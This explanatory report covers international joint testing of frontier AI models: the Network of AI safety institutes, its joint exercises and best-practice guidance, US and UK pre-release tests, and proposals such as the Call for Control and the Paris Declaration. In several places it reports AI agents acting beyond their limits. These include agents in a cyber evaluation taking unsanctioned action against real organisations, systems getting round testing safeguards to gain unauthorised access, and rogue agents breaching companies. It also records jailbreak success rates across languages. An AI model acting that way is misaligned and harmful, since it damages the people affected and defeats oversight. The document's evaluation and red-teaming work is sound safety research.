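# International joint assessment of frontier AI risk: who takes part, common testing standards, and national sovereignty

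## What joint assessment of frontier AI risk is, and who takes part

Joint assessment of frontier AI risk means that public bodies from two or more states work together to test an advanced AI model or judge what harm it could do. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main forum for joint assessment is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), a group of nine countries and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, whatever its title. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

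Most states take no part in joint assessment. Some people want to keep testing within a small group of capable states, some want to open it to all states, and some want the government of the country where the developer is based to test first.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tester picks the tasks and decides how random the model's output may be, how long the model may run, how many attempts it gets, and which software tools it can use. The tester then runs the model and scores the output using a program, a second AI model, or human readers.

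Some evaluations test safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one that several governments carried out in early 2025. The testers took 699 English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They translated these, wholly or in part, into nine other languages and gave them to two models. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. A third model and human annotators both judged each answer, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed.

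Other evaluations measure capability. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later exercise in which two models worked as agents, meaning AI systems that plan steps, use tools and act on the results. The models had ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from one public benchmark and 79 tasks from another.

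A low score on such a test can mean that the model is weak, or that the tester failed to draw out its full ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show that ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. It matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker may put more effort into a model than a hurried tester does. But the Network's members agree in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators should choose between measuring best-case performance and performance in expected everyday use, depending on what they want to know.

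### Why governments test, and why borders matter

Developers test their own models, but governments often want their own evidence, and they usually give security as one reason. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes list cybersecurity, chemical and biological capabilities, and software research and development among the fields where evaluations have to be sound. In these fields a test can show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must act.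 This finding is most useful when it comes from a pre-release test, done before the developer makes the model available to users, because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.

The other common reason is public trust. In a December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, UK ministers present testing as a way to win public confidence, which they expect AI adoption, new jobs and business growth to depend on.

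Neither concern is limited to the country that built the model. A developer can offer a model online to most of the world on the same day. If it publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download and run a copy, and no government can recall the copies. A person in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a company in a third. Safeguards can also be weaker in languages other than the developer's own. Vij and colleagues report that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The two models tested came from a French company and an American one, so the Japanese institute had found a weakness that affected people in Japan in a product whose maker was under another government's authority.

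### Three activities under one name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has mostly compared testing methods. Several institutes run similar tests on the same model and then work out why their scores differ. Judging the model's safety is secondary, and the Network warned readers not to take the results of its 2025 exercise as a sign that any system was safe or fit for release. Any benefit would come later. Once institutes can reproduce each other's results, their governments could move to mutual recognition, an agreement by which one state accepts another's test results.

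A joint pre-release test is closer to what the phrase "joint assessment" suggests. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results from their parallel tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the US company Anthropic had released the month before. This was the first time the two had shared such results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. Each institute ran its own "separate but complementary" tests, so the work was joint mainly in its timing and publication. Such work needs a developer willing to give early access and governments that trust each other with security-sensitive test scenarios. These scenarios involve serious harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure, and their details or results could help an attacker.

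In a shared review of the evidence, experts from many countries read the published research and agree on a summary of it, without running any models themselves. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, to which states outside the Network also send experts. A minister can use a review to get a fair picture of what frontier models in general can do, but not to find out whether the model due out next month is dangerous.

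Ten governments test frontier AI together in the sense that they compare methods. The published case of a shared pre-release test involved two governments, and the Network as a whole appears to have published no such test.

### The Network from 2024 to 2026

The Network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Institutes and government offices from ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called themselves technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, became the chair. NIST, the American standards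 agency that houses it, listed four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

During 2025, the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. At the Network's meeting in Vancouver that July, members also discussed renaming the group, but some objected and the proposal failed. The head of the South Korean institute gave this account to Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The official also said that members would keep working together although their national approaches were diverging, and that Britain would take over the lead from the United States after November.

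In San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "safety" in the group's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members do not all describe the group's purpose in the same way. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British texts refer instead to trust and adoption, and a state outside the group would see these as rather different reasons to join.

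Since then, the members have produced guidance. In February 2026 they published points of agreement, for example that evaluators should fix their objective before testing and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They left open how much evaluators should share about tests of worrying capabilities. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed a first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice on how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable, improve elicitation step by step, keep logs and find errors. The document contains recommendations for third-party evaluators, not a binding standard for the member governments. Alongside it, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible combined with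 selective disclosure, which means publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding details that someone could misuse.

In July 2026 the Network had the same ten members as at its founding. It appears not to have announced a new member or a fourth joint exercise between then and early December 2026.

### Who did what in the three joint exercises

In the pilot in October and November 2024, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly and tested an open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks, including a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The members wanted to learn how to test together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but even on the arithmetic problems, the institutes' first scores differed by more than five percentage points.

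The second exercise, in February 2025, combined the ten-language test of safeguards with a cybersecurity strand, in which the UK ran a public benchmark and a French one. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using simulated tools to avoid real-world harm, and the other covered cybersecurity. The July exercise was the largest the members had run up to then, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. UK AISI names Singapore and itself as leaders of the two strands, while the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan.

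| Role | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK; Japan in the Australian account |
| Ran tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan and Australia (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore, France and South Korea (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (cybersecurity) |
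| Translated | No new translation reported | Japan, Canada, South Korea; other members translated or checked translations | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Annotated | No human annotation reported | Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and others | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Other work | Remaining members gave input | France supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; US and Singapore gave input and analysis on cybersecurity | France and Kenya contributed tasks; Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU analysed transcripts |

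Three members ran tests in the pilot, four in the second exercise and six in the third. Canada and Kenya are not listed as running tests in any of them, but both contributed substantially. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and covered Kiswahili in both language tests. Canada covered Cantonese and Farsi in the second. A state without a large testing laboratory can evidently do useful work in an exercise on fraud or privacy. The evidence for this is weaker in the cybersecurity strands, where the UK, the EU and Australia ran the 2025 tests, although Kenya and Canada helped to analyse the results.

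The United States co-led the pilot but rarely appears in the records of later exercises. Vij and colleagues name nine participants in the second exercise, not including the United States, but they write about the language strand. The Network's February 2025 summary credits the Americans with input and analysis on the cybersecurity strand. Seah and colleagues also name nine participants in the third exercise, not including the United States, though the testers used a version of a hacking benchmark that CAISI had built. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries but doesn't list them.

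UK AISI gives no reason for the American absence, and neither does the Australian department or the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The reason may be political, since a new administration took office in January 2025 and recast the US institute that June, but this is a guess. The United States did not leave the Network. It still led the Network while the third exercise was under way, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

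### The states outside

The Network covers 35 of the 193 UN member states, counting the EU's 27. It has no member in Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia, and one in Africa. The larger states outside it include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

China and India are outside the Network, but both have counterparts to the members' institutes that could take part. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, which spreads its work across universities and other research centres. A month later, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links existing universities and laboratories, some of which test models themselves, and represents them in dealings with foreign institutes. Both bodies are more loosely structured than UK AISI or CAISI. The Network also planned a meeting at India's AI summit in February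 2026.

Other forums are forming alongside the Network. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the same month as the Network's meeting in Seoul. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI.

The members test in Mandarin, Hindi, Telugu and Farsi, which are languages of countries that are not members. Canada's work on Cantonese shows why this is difficult. Its translator wrote the prompts in Cantonese as it is used in Hong Kong, but its annotator judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By that standard, some of the prompts no longer described misuse.

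## The case for testing within a small group of capable states

Few governments have staff who can draw out a frontier model's full abilities, and few have secure computers for testing one. Supporters of keeping testing within a small group argue that these governments can agree on methods quickly among themselves, and that other states can then use what they produce. UK AISI made this case in July 2026, writing that agreement "between institutes with leading expertise in the field" should make evaluations easier to compare.

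The British and American governments had set out a similar plan two years earlier. Under the memorandum summarised in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluation, test at least one publicly available model together, exchange information and explore exchanging staff. Both governments also intended to form similar partnerships with other countries and work towards international testing standards. CAISI is more open about the national interest. NIST says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and that the points agreed in San Diego reflect many of CAISI's own efforts.

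The case also rests on trust, because testers need material that developers guard closely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave the two institutes unprotected models, details of how its safeguards were designed, and live scores from the filters that detect misuse. A company that shares this with two friendly governments may well refuse to share it with thirty, because each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

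Tests of dangerous capabilities can also go wrong. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Supporters of a small group can cite this as a reason to run such tests at a few well-secured sites. But it happened at one of the world's most experienced institutes, so expertise alone evidently does not prevent such incidents.

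Less than seven months passed between the British-American memorandum and the first joint pre-release test. The Network took about as long to finish its guidance after its San Diego meeting. That is quick for governments, but it is hard to know how much the small size helped without a larger group that attempted the same work.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

The Network's eight points of consensus, which UK AISI published in February 2026, cover a test from its purpose to its report.

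| What the point fixes | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide what the evaluation is for before developing or running it, and state this in the report |
| Running the test | Choose between best-case and everyday performance, and set prompts and parameters to match |
| Running the test | Check the quality of the results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts |
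| How far the result applies | Estimate uncertainty, and imitate the software and spending limits of real users |
| How far the result applies | Consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently |
| Report | Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the work |
| Report | Describe each evaluation separately, including its elicitation |
| Report | Make the main findings clear to non-specialists |

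These eight points govern how evaluators work, but they don't name a benchmark, a dangerous capability or a capability threshold. Two institutes could follow all of them, give the same model different tasks, and reach different conclusions about it.

The members left five questions open. One was whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Some evaluators use one, but a public benchmark score can be useful without it. The members also disagreed about how flexible a report template should be, and did not settle what to do first when money and staff are short, what to disclose, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

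Several members then each addressed one question. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision their results would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper testing is worthwhile. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. The EU AI Office also contributed to the series, according to the Canadian paper on disclosure, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

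### The best practice document

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns some of these points into practical instructions for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It covers only existing automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model scores the answers.

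Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, for example to compare two models or to assess the risk of cyber misuse. They should then define the exact ability they want to measure and justify their choice of tasks. A multiple-choice biology quiz, for instance, may be a better measure of what a model has memorized than of whether it could help in a laboratory. Evaluators should also check that the benchmark can still distinguish between strong models, and consider whether a model might have seen the questions in training.

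On comparability, the members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator scores them. Evaluators should always score every model by the same rules, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to know its full ability. If an evaluator gives two models an identical prompt that happens to suit only one of them, it learns little about what the other can do.

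This freedom to adapt creates a problem in elicitation. If an evaluator adjusts a prompt until a model passes certain tasks and reports the score on those same tasks, the score partly reflects the adjustments. The members call this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" and recommend splitting the tasks into three sets. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might explore freely with four, tune prompts and settings on 72, and keep 24 unseen for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the number of tasks in each set usually matters more than the exact split.

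Evaluators should keep records that let someone else trace a result. These should include every input and output, the model version, the settings, the version of the test code and the company that served the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers. Evaluators should label each run as debugging, tuning or final. They should also read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online, and report any output that mentions that the model is being tested.

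Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American guide that CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two parts, adopts the draft's design principles and refers readers to the draft for detail, but leaves out how to interpret results. Other members also contributed. For instance, the three-way split comes from a UK AISI protocol, and some of the scoring advice comes from a Singaporean starter kit. Supporters expect a small group to work roughly this way, with one capable member writing a draft, a few others improving it, and anyone able to use the result.

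The guidance is narrow in scope, however, and excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, assessments by subject experts, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search. These methods matter a great deal for national security, and the American and British institutes had already used several of them together in 2024. The members plan to turn to agents next.

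### The joint American and British tests

In late 2024 the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. This was the deepest cooperation between institutes at the time, since the Network's pilot used a model that was already public.

To test Sonnet, staff at the US and UK institutes ran a first version of the tests on practice tasks, read the output for problems that might be holding the model back, and adjusted prompts and test environments before running the full set (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes tested separately but worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

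The American side relied mostly on public benchmarks, and the British side added tasks of its own. In the cyber tests, the US institute used 40 public challenges, while the UK institute used 47, of which 32 were private. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes tried to get round Sonnet's safeguards and usually succeeded. In biology, the Americans gave each model multiple-choice questions about practical research, with and without software tools. The British published no biology findings for either model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that specialists at four American agencies, including the National Security Agency, also helped the US institute with o1.

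The table gives the main cyber and software scores, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
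| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The model o1 scored ten points higher than the best comparison model on the American cyber challenges and ten points lower on the British ones. Some of this difference may be noise, and the version of o1 tested had trouble using tools, which both institutes tried to work around. Still, a government that had only one of these results could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The institutes jointly concluded that o1 performed largely on par with the comparison models, apart from some additional ability in cryptography. The conflicting results are a good argument for having a second capable tester, but not obviously for limiting the number of testers to two, or to ten.

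### What followed in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the institute's posts, lists no further joint assessment with the Americans until July 2026. In 2025 both institutes moved towards working continuously with individual developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. UK AISI spent months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. At Anthropic, both institutes tested successive versions of the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

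OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can yield more than a single test before release. Both companies took part voluntarily and wrote their own accounts, so they had reason to favor good news, but they described specific faults and fixed them. The two governments did not publish a joint finding from this work.

In 2026 the institutes mostly worked in parallel. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had by then run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, which may make results harder to share even with close allies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's separate agreement with UK AISI. UK AISI also published its own cyber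 evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and agreed to work more closely with Australia and Germany.

In July, the two institutes jointly assessed a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights for download by the 27th. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on the 23rd, before the weights were due. Unlike the 2024 reports, it gives one set of results for both institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models in cyber capability but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously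 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Objections to the small group

One objection is that the Network has worked on testing methods but has never issued a joint verdict on how dangerous a frontier model is. Even the American and British institutes warned that their 2024 results did not show whether a model was safe to release. The institutes reply that capability is only part of risk. A verdict would also have to consider things they had not tested, and governments don't fully agree on what counts as harm. NIST notes that views of acceptable use differ even between the United States and the United Kingdom. The Kimi K3 assessment partly answers the objection, since two governments published a clear shared finding within a week of a launch. But it was preliminary, covered one field and compared capabilities without judging the overall risk, and eight of the Network's ten members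 took no part.

A second complaint is that the guidance is not binding. Evaluators can ignore it, and developers can refuse them access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the goodwill of companies, and that its early access has come under threat. Supporters can answer that members agree on voluntary guidance faster than on rules and can revise it as models change, and that governments can make it binding later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so guidance on how to achieve this is useful there. The Australian government summarised the guidance in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) a day after UK AISI announced it, which makes the text easier to find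 but is weak evidence that anyone will follow it. Better test methods also do not oblige developers to give evaluators access.

Critics can also say that the members chose themselves. The members' defenders reply that the documents are public, that they were written for users outside the Network too, and that other countries can build their own institutes, often with British help. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June to create an institute that will work with partners towards common standards. But Germany already belongs to the Network through the EU, so its example is a poor guide to the prospects of a country such as Brazil or Indonesia.

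How much the self-selection matters probably depends on what the members are deciding. A government that had no say in the three-way split of test tasks loses very little by adopting it, because the reason for the split is the same in every country. That government would have much more reason to want a vote if the members decided which capabilities are dangerous and at what level a developer has to act.

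## The case for opening assessment to all states under common rules

Supporters of open assessment want every state to have a say in decisions about frontier AI risk, because people everywhere bear the risks. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an international agreement, argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from these risks unless they cooperate.

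Some supporters see this as a sovereignty question. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a group of Nobel laureates, AI leaders and former heads of government write that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, applied this principle to small states at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026. The Chinese news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) says she argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. On this view, a state that relies entirely on other countries' testers has already lost some control over its own security, even if those testers are competent and friendly.

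A country exposed to the risks of frontier AI, such as Bolivia, may need a say in the tests as well as access to the results, even if the American and British institutes test well and publish what they find. One reason is that testers choose what to look for. Japan's institute had a reason to test safeguards in Japanese, but no member of the Network has an equally strong reason to test them in Quechua. Another reason is that testers can have a stake in the outcome. CAISI openly advocates American interests, and most of the companies that give it early access are American. A government deciding whether its hospitals should rely on one of these companies' products could reasonably want to help set the rules for testing it.

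In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres stated the broad principle that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Many governments at least want to discuss AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017.

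### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the most direct government statement of this view on 21 September 2026. A few days earlier, Støre had compared AI companies with arms makers. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he told a news agency "we" would have stepped in if three heads of defence companies had said they were losing control of their products.

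*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short text from the President of the Republic of Finland, opens with recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then makes separate demands of companies, governments and UN members.

The call is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is stronger than any word in the Network's guidance, but the call doesn't specify which authority would compel a company to test. It also doesn't define a qualified evaluator or sufficient access. Sufficient access could mean access to a model without its safeguards, which Anthropic gave the American and British institutes, or little more than an ordinary customer account.

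Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Of these demands, access matters most to states outside the Network, and governments could provide it in very different ways. They could train staff in Brasília or Jakarta to run tests, which would let those states judge a model for themselves. Sending them reports written in London would be much cheaper and faster, but they would still have to trust someone else's judgement.

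The UN's members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Verification would presumably mean checking that a developer had run the tests it reported and had described the results honestly. The call to "explore" an institution commits nobody to creating one, and it leaves open who would set the thresholds.

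Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish page lists 22 people: 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, two of them from Finland, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the same totals of 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a count of 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call is still open for endorsement, or the later count may include Finland twice.

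The list includes five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through von der Leyen, the EU. It does not include the governments of France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom or the United States. Eight of the 20 countries on the list belong to the Network neither directly nor through the EU: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Support for common rules therefore extends to states that can test for themselves, and some states with little published testing experience are willing to back mandatory tests.

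### From Paris to Manchester

Three further proposals followed within ten weeks. None of the four texts contains a penalty.

| Proposal | Backers | Main duties | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries; European Commission president | Testing before release, access for evaluators, common standards, incident reports, help with capacity | None | None yet; states would explore an institution that can enable verification |
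| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | Common evaluation framework, published findings, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | None | Oversight by national authorities |
| Guterres's framework, 23 November | Proposal by the UN Secretary-General; no signatories | Safety measures, a testing regime, basic oversight requirements | Within a year | "Independent, credible oversight", in a form still to be agreed |
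| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposal by the UK; no signatories | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | The UK's G20 presidency in 2027 | Not specified |

The Paris Declaration and what the press calls the "Paris Call" are the same document. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has almost identical wording. However, the French and Dutch versions include verification among the matters that urgently need results, while the Canadian version leaves it out, which is awkward for anyone who wants checks on developers.

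The lists of signatories also differ, partly because the declaration remained open to new signatories. Canada's list has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada's list also has ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list has nine, omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

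For states outside the Network, the most useful part of the declaration is the signatories' promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The signatories also want the Network to help make methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. This would give non-members access to much of what joint testing produces. How much would reach the repository depends on what governments and companies call sensitive, and findings about cyber and biological capabilities are the most likely to be left out.

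The declaration is weaker on testing than the September call. Developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already refuses outside testers could sign the declaration and change very little. The declaration leaves safety standards for national authorities to establish or recognise, and it drops the September idea of an international institution. The signatories will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

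In exchange, the declaration has the signatures of companies that build frontier models, and it covers some things the September call doesn't. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The French group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The criticism seems fair, because the text sets no shared limits on risk. A developer and a government could both keep to it while disagreeing about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

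Guterres's proposal would include more countries but is less specific. At the close of the Bridgetown summit, hosted by the UN and Barbados, he asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share lessons from near misses as well as serious incidents. At the Security Council a day later, he added common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

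Countries can use common testing methods without relying on one global laboratory. 谭 reports that Guterres said no single model suits every country. Guterres asked for comparable evaluations, shared terms and stronger national capacity to check that AI systems work safely in local conditions. Mottley similarly wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit's participants proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI models, which would give countries a basic level of computing power. This is perhaps the most practical of these ideas, because a country can't repeat another's test without machines to run it on. Countries would still need trained evaluators and access to unreleased models.

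*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out the plan for the Manchester Compact, the newest of the four. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and will use Britain's G20 presidency to seek this agreement. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so the compact could reach states that the September call and the Paris Declaration have not. But the G20 leaves out most UN members. Burnham would be asking the large economies to agree first, and states such as Barbados and Sierra Leone would have to join by another route.

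### Two shared reviews of the evidence

States have already opened the review of published research, one part of assessment, quite widely. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed to convene a global expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel, Quartz reported. This led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The nominees comment on drafts, but independent writers decide what the report concludes. The writers may judge how strong the evidence for a risk is, but they do not recommend policies.

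More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including the UK, China and the EU. The United States declined to back it, TIME reported. The writers still finished the edition without the support of the country with the most leading developers.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate from states. A UN timeline traces it to the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set its terms in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call for candidates, rather than each government nominating one, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes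 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel reviews existing research and produces an annual summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore warn governments about a danger, as it did in June 2026 when it said that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", but it cannot tell them what to do about it. Its terms also exclude military uses of AI, and with them some of the questions that matter most to national security.

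Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, while the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a voice. This helps states with few experts of their own, which can enter a negotiation with a summary their governments helped to authorise instead of one from a company or a rival. But if a developer and two institutes keep a dangerous finding to themselves, neither the panel's members nor the governments that rely on them can consider it.

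### Missing states, slow bodies and unequal expertise

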